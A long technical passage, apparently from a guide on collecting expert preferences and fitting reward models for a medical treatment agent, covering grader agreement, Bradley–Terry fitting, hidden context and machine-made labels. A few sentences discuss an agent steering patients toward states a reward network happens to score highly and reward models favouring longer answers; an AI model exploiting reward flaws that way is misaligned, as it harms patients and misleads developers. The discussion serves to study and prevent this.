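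This calculation treats each case as having two graders, as 94% of them did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa depends on the pass rate as well as on how often the physicians agree. With a pass rate of 50%, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.55. Developers should therefore report raw agreement and the pass rate alongside kappa.

#### What the residual contains

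Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the labels by source. Differences between physicians in overall leniency accounted for 2.4% and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was residual, which they interpret as pattern noise plus occasion noise. The small share from leniency means that a few harsh or generous physicians were not the main source of disagreement. Discounting the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

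The interpretation of the residual is less certain, because their statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. If one answer warns a patient about chest pain and another does not, and both physicians label them accordingly, the difference between the two labels goes into the residual, even though it reflects a real difference between the answers that the physicians agree on.

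The published totals allow a rough estimate of how much of the residual is of this kind. When graders have similar pass rates, kappa equals the share of label variation that two graders of the same case have in common, which here is about 36%. Criteria account for 15.8 percentage points of that, and the other 21 or so must come from differences between cases that the physicians agreed about. So roughly a quarter of the 81.8% residual reflects agreed differences in quality, and the remaining 61 points or so are disagreement that leniency does not explain.

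Those 61 points may not all be noise either. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data don't show whether a grade reflects the physician's settled view or a passing lapse. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge this, and suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of the residual. They base the range on a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia. Atypia, where cells look abnormal but not clearly cancerous, is among the hardest diagnoses in that field, so the range is little more than a guess for HealthBench. Measuring occasion noise there would require physicians to grade some cases twice without knowing it.

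#### Missing information

The most practical result is that graders disagreed more often when information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, and this holds however one interprets the residual. In a separate process, physicians had already tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing information or ambiguous wording, against 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, which makes the odds of disagreement 2.55 times as high. For a separate set of tags that covered only missing context, the odds were 1.56 times as high. Where the facts were complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, graders disagreed on 13.4% of cases, almost the same as with no uncertainty. One possible reason is that physicians can agree that an answer should admit the evidence is unclear, even when they would treat the patient differently.

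For the blood-pressure agent, this suggests adding the details doctors would have asked about, such as urine output or a history of heart failure, to a chart before paying for more opinions on it. Adding them would probably not remove most disagreement, because the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in whether graders disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict disputed cases from numerical representations of the text's meaning, and did no better than chance. To find out which cases divide the panel, a developer will have to send each case to more than one doctor.

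### How accurately a model could predict the labels

Repeat agreement limits how well any model can predict an expert's answers. Suppose a doctor has a settled judgement on each chart but records the wrong option with probability $e$, independently each time. Her two answers to the same chart match if she records her judgement correctly both times or slips both times, so repeat agreement is

$$A=(1-e)^2+e^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

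With 80% repeat agreement, $e$ is about 0.11. A model that correctly predicted the doctor's settled judgement on every chart would still match only about 89% of her recorded answers. This is higher than her 80% agreement with herself because only one of the two answers being compared can contain a slip.

The 89% ceiling holds only if slips are equally likely on every chart, which is doubtful. At the other extreme, she might always answer 60% of the charts the same way and toss a coin on the rest. Repeat agreement would still be 80%, since half of the coin-toss charts would match by luck, but no model could predict more than 80% of her answers. A developer who knows only the repeat agreement can therefore place the ceiling only between 80% and 89%. The next step is fitting a reward model, which usually represents this unreliability with a single parameter, choice consistency, and so assumes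 a particular pattern of slips.

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of strong preferences. People repeated those preferences only 74% of the time, which by the same reasoning puts the ceiling between 74% and 85%. The model's result therefore looks better against this ceiling than against a target of 100%. Only ten people took part in the repeats, so the true ceiling could be some way outside that range.

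Repeat agreement doesn't measure whether the doctor is right. If a misleading line in the chart leads her to make the same mistake on both days, her answers match and she scores as reliable in the audit.

### When a copy outperforms the expert

A model that learns an expert's settled judgement without her slips can make better decisions than she does. Suppose the doctor's settled judgement is correct on 90% of charts and she slips on 11% of them. Her recorded answers are right about 81% of the time, including the few occasions when a slip corrects a mistaken judgement. A model that recovered her settled judgement exactly from those answers would be right 90% of the time.

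Lewis Goldberg tested this idea in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970). He used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had judged, from personality-test scores, whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the test scores, to predict those judgements. Most of the formulas agreed with the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists they modelled did. Colin Camerer reviewed later tests in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) and found that such models usually beat the judges, though generally by a small margin.

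The formulas may not have captured each expert's skill. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found in *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974) that formulas with random weights also outperformed the judges on average, provided each weight had the right sign. Much of the benefit seems to come from applying sensible factors in the same way every time, which a model can do without reproducing the expert's priorities very accurately.

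The advantage can disappear at the bedside. Goldberg's psychologists and his formulas used the same test scores, but an intensive-care doctor also sees that the patient is grey and sweating, which may not be in the record. A model without this information may lose more accuracy than it gains from removing slips. A large neural network trained on few labels can also learn the slips themselves, which Goldberg's formulas were too simple to do.

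Averaging several experts removes slips in a similar way. If five doctors share the same settled judgements and each slips independently on 11% of charts, a majority of them will be wrong about their shared judgement on only about 1.2%. Errors that the doctors have in common stay. For scores, if each doctor's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two doctors' errors have correlation $\rho$, the error in the average of $n$ doctors has variance

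$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With $\rho=0.3$, averaging ten doctors' answers reduces the variance to 37% of a single doctor's, and averaging a thousand would still leave it above 30%. If the whole panel trained at a hospital that gave too much fluid, averaging produces a very precise estimate of that habit. An audit within the panel cannot find the error, because the doctors agree with one another and give the same answers when asked again. Finding it requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a randomised trial, patient outcomes or doctors trained elsewhere.

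### Whether a recorded preference is genuine

Calculations based on slips assume that the expert has a settled judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this assumption often fails in RLHF. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or gave different answers when the wording changed. They sort recorded answers into four types: genuine preferences; non-attitudes, which come from people with no real preference; constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind; and measurement artefacts, which come from faulty questions or misunderstood tasks.

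Their evidence comes from two public collections of ratings by ordinary people. In one, PRISM, a rater gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and classified 57% of them as non-attitudes. Because they had selected these cases for inconsistency, that figure does not show how common non-attitudes are in RLHF data as a whole. In the other, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

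Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and that removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results instead of averaging out. But the scale itself may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent raters would improve a reward model. Removing them would also change whose judgement the agent learns, so the decision is not only about data quality.

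Ghafouri and colleagues argue that standard RLHF cannot resolve these inconsistencies with a better statistical model of noise, because no such model can recover a preference that never existed. They also report that inconsistencies remained among raters who passed attention checks, so inattention does not fully explain them. To limit the cost of checking consistency, they suggest repeating a small share of items.

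It is unclear how far the argument applies to professionals, because both collections used lay raters. A doctor choosing between fluids and a vasopressor can draw on training and experience, and working out her answer while reading the chart is a normal part of clinical reasoning. She may also change her answer because she thinks the two treatments are about equally good, which is itself a view. Auditors can check for this by offering "no real difference" and "I need more information" as answers. Non-attitudes seem more likely when a developer asks a specialist to rate something outside her training, such as the tone of a computer's explanation on a seven-point scale.

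Repeat agreement cannot detect differences in how experts understand the question. If one doctor takes "better plan" to mean safer for the next hour and another takes it to mean more likely to get the patient home, both may answer consistently. Asking a few doctors to explain their choices would quickly reveal the problem.

Ghafouri and colleagues expect genuine preferences to predict what people do. On that test, experts' written standards can be poor predictors of their practice. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese test of medical language models, physicians wrote 30 criteria for a good answer to each case. Other physicians then answered 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians marked the answers. On average, the answers met 34% of the criteria.

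The gap has several possible causes besides insincere standards. Most physicians in the pool that wrote and marked the answers were residents, still in training. The cases were also harder than usual, because the researchers had dropped those on which language models scored well. And busy doctors leave out much that they know. Whatever the cause, an agent rewarded for meeting all 30 criteria would learn to write answers unlike any that these physicians gave. Before training on such a list, a developer could show the physicians good answers that miss particular criteria and ask whether the omission would change their decision.

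## Collecting expert comparisons and fitting a reward model

After choosing a panel and measuring its consistency, the developer decides what to ask the experts. An intensive-care doctor could compare two treatment plans, score one plan from 0 to 100, mark it against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), or rewrite it. A rewrite also provides a comparison, since the developer can usually assume that the doctor prefers her own version to the draft.

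### Comparisons and rubrics

The most direct test of comparisons against rubrics comes from law. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge answers to 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as redrafting an indemnification clause or preparing questions for jurors. For each task, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate answer. The lawyers alternated between methods, comparing the three answers in pairs on one task and scoring each answer against an expert-written rubric on the next. This produced 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores.

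Comparisons recovered the intended order far better than rubric scores did. Their mean rank correlation with that order was 0.908, against 0.150 for rubric scores (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The median time was 1.9 minutes per comparison and 4.7 minutes per rubric score.

The correlations make individual lawyers look more accurate than they were. Each correlation uses the combined judgements of everyone who did the task, which can turn a weak tendency into a reliable ranking. In a single comparison, lawyers picked the answer from the higher quality level 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put a pair in the intended order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The rubric did poorly partly because its criteria often missed the differences between answers. When the researchers compared answers from different quality levels on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters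 of the comparisons were ties.

The study's main limitation is that a prompt created the quality levels. The prompt raised or lowered six qualities together, including precision, completeness and nuance, whereas a real draft may be thorough but unclear. It also changed the length, and in 99.3% of pairs the higher-level answer was longer. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answer in some pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers then made 300 comparisons. The share of comparisons in which they chose the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

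Suppose that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If $L$ is the part of the preference that goes with length and $Q$ is the rest, then

$$0.703=0.5+Q+L,\qquad 0.437=0.5+Q-L$$

which gives $L=0.133$ and $Q=0.070$. About two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance went with length. Some of that may be sound judgement, because a longer legal answer often covers more. But at equal length, lawyers would have picked the excellent answer only about 57% of the time, which is close to the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures cover different pairs, and the length test did not include rubric scores, so it is unclear how much of the advantage of comparisons would remain. Even the time saved may partly come from lawyers using length as a shortcut.

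A comparison also doesn't record why the expert preferred one answer. A rubric score shows an auditor which criterion an answer failed, and a developer can use the criteria as a reward, although training on them has its own problems. For the blood-pressure agent, a reasonable compromise is to collect comparisons for most charts and ask for a short written reason on a sample of them. The reasons would show whether doctors are choosing the better treatment or the more detailed plan.

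### The Bradley–Terry model

The formula for the Bradley–Terry model, which most developers use to turn comparisons into rewards, is:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap in favour of A grows. Choice consistency, $\beta$, is how reliably the expert chooses the plan with the higher reward, and at $\beta=0$ she chooses at random. Doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so developers cannot separate $\beta$ from the size of the rewards using comparisons alone, and they usually set $\beta=1$.

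Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. If $a_i^+$ is the plan the expert chose in comparison $i$ and $a_i^-$ is the one she rejected, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood:

$$\log \mathcal{L}(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(a_i^+)-r(a_i^-)]\big)$$

#### A case worked by hand

Ten doctors compare plans A and B for one chart, and eight prefer A. With $\beta=1$, the likelihood is highest when the predicted probability equals the observed share:

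$$\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)=0.8\quad\Rightarrow\quad r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\ln 4\approx 1.39$$

A training program approaches this figure in small steps. Each vote pushes the gap up or down in proportion to the probability that the current rewards gave the other answer. At a gap of zero, both answers have a probability of 0.5, so the eight votes for A push the gap up with a force of $8\times0.5=4$ and the two votes for B push it down with a force of $2\times0.5=1$. At a gap of 1.39, A has a probability of 0.8, so the upward force of $8\times0.2=1.6$ equals the downward force of $2\times0.8=1.6$ and the gap stops moving.

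Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the gap. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.16 to 2.94, which includes zero. If 80 out of 100 doctors preferred A, the interval would narrow to 0.90 to 1.88. If all ten preferred A, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, so developers usually add a small penalty for large rewards.

The gap in fitted reward between two plans reflects how reliably doctors prefer one to the other, which may differ from how much better that plan is. If two plans were identical except that one included an unnecessary blood test, nearly every doctor would prefer the plan without it. The fitted gap would be large even though the test would hardly leave the patient worse off. A choice with serious risks on both sides could split the panel evenly and produce a gap near zero.

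#### Fitting a reward model for many charts

No developer can collect ten opinions on every possible chart, so a neural network has to generalise from the ones that doctors have judged. The procedure has five steps:

1. Doctors see two plans for the same chart and choose one.
2. The network reads the chart with each plan separately and produces a score for each.
3. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability for the doctor's choice.
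4. The training program adjusts the network to raise the log of that probability across all the pairs, and stops when predictions on a separate set of charts no longer improve.
5. The developer tests the finished model on new charts and on doctors whose answers played no part in training.

A reward model cannot learn from comparisons within a chart whether one patient's situation is better than another's, because adding 5 to the reward of every plan for that chart changes none of the differences in reward between them. An agent that adds up rewards over a whole stay could therefore end up steering patients towards situations where the network happens to give high scores. To address this, doctors can compare whole courses of treatment, much as Christiano and colleagues had people compare video clips. Alternatively, doctors can take the later hours into account when comparing two actions, and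 the agent can then choose the highest-scoring action each hour without adding scores together.

### What the model assumes about the experts

The formula gives the whole panel one reward function, as if every doctor weighed drug harm against low blood pressure in the same way. To test this, a developer can fit a second model with a separate adjustment to the reward for each type of hospital. If that model predicts new answers better, the doctors do not all weigh the two harms in the same way, and the developer should keep the separate rewards and decide openly how to combine them. The developer could also fit an adjustment for each doctor, but this requires many answers from each one.

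A single score also puts the plans in a fixed order, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. A panel's majority preferences can break this rule even when each member's ranking is consistent. If three doctors rank the plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The developer can look for such cycles by asking about all three pairs for some charts. Bradley–Terry is stricter, because it also predicts the size of the majority. If 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the odds are 4 to 1 each time and multiply to 16 to 1, so 94% should prefer A to C. If only 80% do, one score per plan cannot fit the data. The alternative is a model that predicts the answer for each pair without scoring the plans. There may then be no best plan, and the developer has to train the agent to win as many comparisons as possible against the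 alternatives.

The likelihood is calculated as if every answer were independent, but one doctor's errors tend to resemble one another. Suppose ten doctors each make ten comparisons, and any two errors by the same doctor have a correlation of 0.2. The 100 answers then carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. The developer can check for this by refitting the model many times on random samples of doctors and seeing whether the results vary more than with random samples of answers. Yang and colleagues calculated their uncertainty this way. Because only 12 lawyers took part in the length test, the 95% interval for its 26.7-point drop runs from 11 to 41 points. Adding a term for each doctor to the model can account for errors that the doctor repeats.

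Neither step helps with an error that the whole panel shares, such as a preference for longer plans. Detecting such an error requires an experiment, such as editing two plans to reverse which is longer and checking whether the experts' preference changes. The developer can then include length as a separate term when fitting the reward model and leave that term out when scoring the agent's plans, though this may also remove credit for useful detail.

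Using a single value of $\beta$ assumes that all the doctors are equally competent. Giving each doctor $j$ her own value, $\beta_j$, removes that assumption. When the reward gap is 1, a doctor with $\beta_j=2$ chooses the better plan 88% of the time, and one with $\beta_j=0.5$ chooses it only 62% of the time. The fitted values can be misleading because they depend on how well each doctor agrees with the rest of the panel, so the only doctor who has read a new trial would look incompetent. Repeating some comparisons without telling the doctors and including charts with a known right answer give a fairer estimate. $\beta_j$ may also need to vary by type of case, because a doctor can be more skilled at some than others.

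The formula also implies that mistakes are rare when one plan is much better, but a tired doctor can click the wrong button on an easy chart. To allow for this, a developer can mix in a small chance $\varepsilon$ of a random answer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big)$$

Without that term, one misclick on an obvious case can have more influence on the rewards than several careful answers on hard ones.

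The remaining assumption is that the prompt, meaning the chart and plans given to the network, contains everything that affects the doctor's choice. She may know that her hospital is short of infusion pumps, or assume that an elderly patient has a weak heart. The developer can ask doctors what else they would want to know, add that fact to the chart for half of the panel, and see whether the two halves divide differently between the plans. If the agent will have this fact when it is deployed, the fact should become an input. If not, the reward model needs a way to represent the disagreement that the missing fact causes.

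### When pooled comparisons mislead

A failure of the shared-scale or full-information assumption can lead to the wrong recommendation even if the sample of experts is perfect and nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of experts value fluids at 1 and a vasopressor at 0.5 for a certain chart. The other 40% value fluids at −3, because they fear fluid in the lungs, and a vasopressor at 0.5. Every expert always chooses the option they value more, so 60% choose fluids. The fitted gap is

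$$r(\text{fluids})-r(\text{vasopressor})=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$$

in favour of fluids. But the average value of fluids is $0.6\times1+0.4\times(-3)=-0.6$, against 0.5 for the vasopressor. More experts would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

No fitting method can solve this problem from the same answers. If the 40% valued fluids at 0.4 instead of −3, they would still choose the vasopressor every time, and the data would be identical. Yet the average value of fluids would now be 0.76, making them the better choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an answer but is missing from the reward model's input, including the expert's identity, her mood and unrecorded facts about the patient. With hidden context, no method that learns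 only from comparisons is guaranteed to rank options by their average value, even with unlimited data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry, fitted to pooled comparisons, still ranks options correctly by their average value if hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to each option. The example doesn't meet this condition because the experts agree about the vasopressor but differ greatly about fluids.

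Whether the average is the right target depends on why the experts disagree. If 40% of patients with such a chart have heart failure that the doctor can see but the record omits, the average describes what would happen to patients, and recommending fluids is a mistake. If the doctors have different priorities, it is much less clear that one doctor's −3 can be weighed against another's 1. Averages also give the most influence to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. A developer who wants the majority view may be content with the fitted answer.

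#### A hidden voting rule

With more than two options, the fitted rewards may not even follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry ranks options by their Borda count, a voting score based on how often each option beats the others. Their proof assumes unlimited data, every pair appearing equally often, and a small penalty on large rewards. For example, the experts could have a third option, waiting for an hour, which they all value at 0. The 60% would then rank fluids first, vasopressor second and waiting third, while the 40% would rank vasopressor first, waiting second and fluids third.

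| Option | Share preferring it to fluids | Share preferring it to the vasopressor | Share preferring it to waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Vasopressor | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Waiting | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The vasopressor now comes first, although most experts still prefer fluids to each of the alternatives. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, a Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Here the change happens to favour the option with the higher average value. But the recommendation depends on whether the developer included an option that nobody ranks first, and a developer who picks comparison plans for convenience may never notice this.

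Borda counts also reward dishonest answers. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer waiting to the vasopressor, the vasopressor's total would fall to 0.8, waiting's would rise to 1.0, and fluids would win with 1.2. Most doctors answering a paid survey have little reason to do this, but a panel might if it knows the agent will set policy for its own hospital.

In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) examine when one group's preferences entirely determine the fitted ranking. Applied to the three treatments, their result means that if the first group supplied more than two-thirds of the answers, the fitted order would match that group's order exactly, and the smaller group's fear of fluid in the lungs would have no effect. They also prove that if everyone objects to unsafe actions strongly enough to outweigh any other preference, a single reward ranks every safe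 course of action above every unsafe one. In simulated tasks where one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward favoured safe behaviour but overrated that group's particular goals. Pooled comparisons may therefore be adequate for teaching an agent what every doctor would refuse to do, but much less reliable for choosing between treatments on which the panel disagrees.

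#### Models that represent disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each option a range of values instead of a single score. In one version, the network produces a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$ for each option. The chance of preferring A to B is then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

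where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the one in Bradley–Terry. A large standard deviation marks an option whose value seems to depend on something missing from the input. The model also gives an overall measure, $r^2$, which is the share of the variation in value that the visible information explains.

The test used a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the reward model's input did not include which instruction applied. The $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 on the mixture. The lower value on the mixture correctly indicated that the input was missing information that affected the raters' choices.

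They then tested whether the reward models preferred harmful answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A standard model trained on the mixture did so 25% of the time. A version of the new method scoring each option by the low end of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The gain came from the cautious scoring, since the same version without it preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time.

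For the blood-pressure agent, such a model could flag fluids as an option that some experts consider dangerous. It would need comparisons with several other treatments, because a 60–40 split on a single pair fits many different ranges. The proof that comparisons may leave the average value undetermined also still applies. The developer can fill that gap by asking experts, after some comparisons, whether the plan they rejected would be slightly worse or would put the patient at risk. Differences in leniency can affect these answers as much as any other rating, but the answers would distinguish a value of −3 from one of 0.4.

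### What experts believe about the agent

The expert's opinion of the agent is one piece of hidden context. Suppose plan A is to give a little fluid and check the patient again in an hour, and plan B is to start a vasopressor now. Plan A is better if the agent will notice the patient getting worse, but riskier if it won't. A doctor who doubts that the agent will notice may choose B for a patient she would treat with A herself.

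Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, build this into the preference model. For a choice between two single actions, their formula amounts to

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\mathrm{Adv}_b(s,A)-\mathrm{Adv}_b(s,B)]\big)$$

Here $b$ is the policy that the expert believes the agent will follow later. The advantage, $\mathrm{Adv}_b(s,A)$, is how much better the long-run result would be if the agent took action $A$ now and then followed $b$ than if it followed $b$ from the start.

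An experiment tested whether beliefs change preferences. One group first saw a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video at this stage. All three groups then chose between pairs of videos of the car, one faster and one more cautious. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

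The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The participants were also members of the public, and few doctors will have seen anything as vivid as a crash before they assess a treatment agent. The study shows that opinions of an agent can affect comparisons, but it gives little idea of how large the effect would be among specialists.

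An expert's comparisons usually produce the best results when the expert has an accurate belief about how the agent will behave, but not always. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, and varied how often it moved at random and how often the labeller assumed it would. When the agent never moved at random, it scored 7.9 on average with a labeller who assumed no random moves, and 3.5 with one who assumed random moves half of the time. When the agent moved at random half of the time, it scored −7.4 with a labeller who assumed this and −8.5 with one who assumed no random moves. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it scored 3.1 with a labeller who assumed no random moves and only 1.5 with one who assumed the correct rate.

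Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling experts about the agent's known limits and showing them examples of its current behaviour before they make comparisons. The examples should be typical, because showing only successes biases the answers. For the blood-pressure agent, doctors also need to know how often a nurse will check the patient and who can stop the treatment. Since the agent changes during training, the developer should record which version each doctor had seen. A preference for the cautious plan may be out of date once the agent reliably notices when patients get worse.

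### Labels that stand in for experts' answers

Specialists' time is expensive, so developers often use a language model to produce some or all of the comparisons. The resulting data may be useful, but papers can describe it as expert preference even when few experts made any of the comparisons.

#### Google's AMIE

AMIE is a Google research system for conversations between patients and an AI doctor. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model for its dialogue agent on 4,483 pairs of answers. The pairs fall into three groups according to how the researchers decided which answer was better.

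| What the pairs contained | Number of pairs | Which answer counted as better |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 470 | The one a human expert chose |
| Advice on heart disease and breast cancer cases | 1,573 | The human expert's, by default |
| Replies, explanations of exam answers, and record summaries | 2,440 | The one Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model, scored higher |

Experts chose between the two answers in only about one pair in ten. The default rule of preferring the expert's answer is reasonable if experts nearly always give better advice than the system, but it mislabels pairs where the system's advice was better. A reward model trained on pairs labelled this way could learn to score answers by who wrote them instead of how good they are. The researchers reduced this risk for the heart cases by rewriting AMIE's answers in the experts' shorter and more specific style.

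The machine-rated pairs have a different weakness, which is that they may reflect the biases of the Gemini model that rated them. While designing another part of the system, Palepu and colleagues had the same model choose between computer-generated treatment plans and plans written by experts. It chose the generated plans 75% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the criterion and the design. The researchers attribute this at least partly to a known bias of language models towards machine-written text. Some of the preference may be justified, since specialists in a blinded study rated AMIE's management reasoning as no worse than that of primary care physicians. A bias against human writing would not have directly affected the reward model's training labels, because Gemini was comparing two machine-written answers, but a preference for long or detailed answers could have.

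#### Legal comparisons made by models

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) wanted a reward model that favours answers supported by the supplied documents, and favours declining to answer when those documents are insufficient. They had four language models answer 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Another language model judged whether each answer was faithful to the documents, correct and complete. A fixed rule then turned these judgements into 1,220 preference pairs. For example, if the documents lacked the answer, the rule always ranked declining above attempting an answer.

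When three other judge models assessed the same answers, their judgements matched the original preference in 91.7% of pairs and reversed it in 1.2%, and most of the remaining pairs became ties. The labels therefore depend little on which judge model the developer picks. Lawyers might still disagree with them, because judge models may share the same blind spots. The legal expertise in these pairs comes from the questions, the reference answers and the rule, and no lawyer chose between the answers. Answer length was a problem here too, and the trained models improved substantially once Franzone and colleagues added pairs of answers with similar lengths.

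For *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), legal annotators wrote a rubric for each question, a model or a fixed rule scored the answers, and an annotator checked each proposed pair. The researchers kept only the 1,331 pairs on which the annotator and the automatic score agreed. In a blind check of 5% of these, two people agreed 79% of the time, but with about 67 pairs the margin of error is roughly ten points either way.

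Human checking removes many errors, but keeping only the pairs where legal annotators agreed with the automatic score also removes the cases where they saw something the score missed. The best language model tested picked the right answer in 87% of the remaining pairs, which probably overstates its accuracy on a full range of legal questions. Its accuracy rose to 92% when it could see a reference answer, so a developer may get more from asking lawyers to write reference answers than from having a model judge without them.

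On the tasks that Yang and colleagues used, judge models reproduced lawyers' preferences much less accurately. When GPT-5.4 compared the answers in pairs, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.375 with the lawyers' rankings. A smaller model from the same family reached 0.611, so a more capable model does not necessarily match expert judgement more closely.

#### Preferences taken from clinical notes

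Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, tried to obtain doctors' judgements without asking for them. They used records of 25,370 intensive-care stays from a later version of the MIMIC database. A language model read the summary that doctors wrote when each patient left hospital or died, and scored the course of illness from 1 to 5. Patients who died scored 1 or 2, and survivors scored from 3 for a poor recovery to 5 for a good one. A stay with a higher score counted as preferred to one with a lower score.

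They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the part of each stay between 24 hours before the sepsis diagnosis and 48 hours after it. The reward for this part, $\tau$, is the sum of the rewards at each step:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)$$

Pairs with a larger score difference received more weight, as did summaries with more information about sepsis treatment. Policies trained on this reward were associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support, and with about the same mortality as policies trained on outcomes alone.

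The notes contain information that a survival figure lacks, such as complications and how well the patient responded to treatment. But the scale mainly grades the patient's outcome, which can differ from the quality of care. Good care sometimes ends in death, and a doctor who knows the outcome may describe the earlier decisions differently. The pairs also compare different patients, so the network could predict many of the comparisons from how ill each patient was, without learning which treatment was better. The resulting reward would still give the agent some guidance, since treatment affects how ill a patient becomes, but it would be closer to an outcome reward than to expert judgement.

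Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries themselves to check the language model's scores. This can show whether the model scores a summary as a doctor would. To test whether the scores reflect doctors' views of the treatment, doctors would instead have to compare the treatment decisions in two similar cases without knowing how either ended.

Any developer who uses substitute labels can run a similar test by recording where each label came from and setting aside a few hundred comparisons that experts made. The developer then trains one reward model on the remaining expert comparisons and another on those plus the machine-made ones, and tests both on the comparisons set aside. If the machine-made comparisons do not improve the predictions, the developer should leave them out.

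## Inferring a reward from recorded decisions

To use IRL, a developer has to turn hospital charts into a record of situations and the actions doctors took, assume something about how doctors choose, and find the reward that best explains those actions. Doctors then inspect the inferred reward.

### Preparing the records

The developer first divides each patient's stay into equal time steps and records the situation and the action at each one. A step should be long enough for a treatment to take effect and short enough to contain a single decision. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) used two-hour steps for patients with low blood pressure because fluids and vasopressors should both work within that time. The recorded situation should contain only what the doctor could have known at that point. If the developer fills a gap in the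 blood results by drawing a line between the 2 p.m. and 6 p.m. tests, the situation recorded for 4 p.m. depends on the 6 p.m. result, which did not exist yet.

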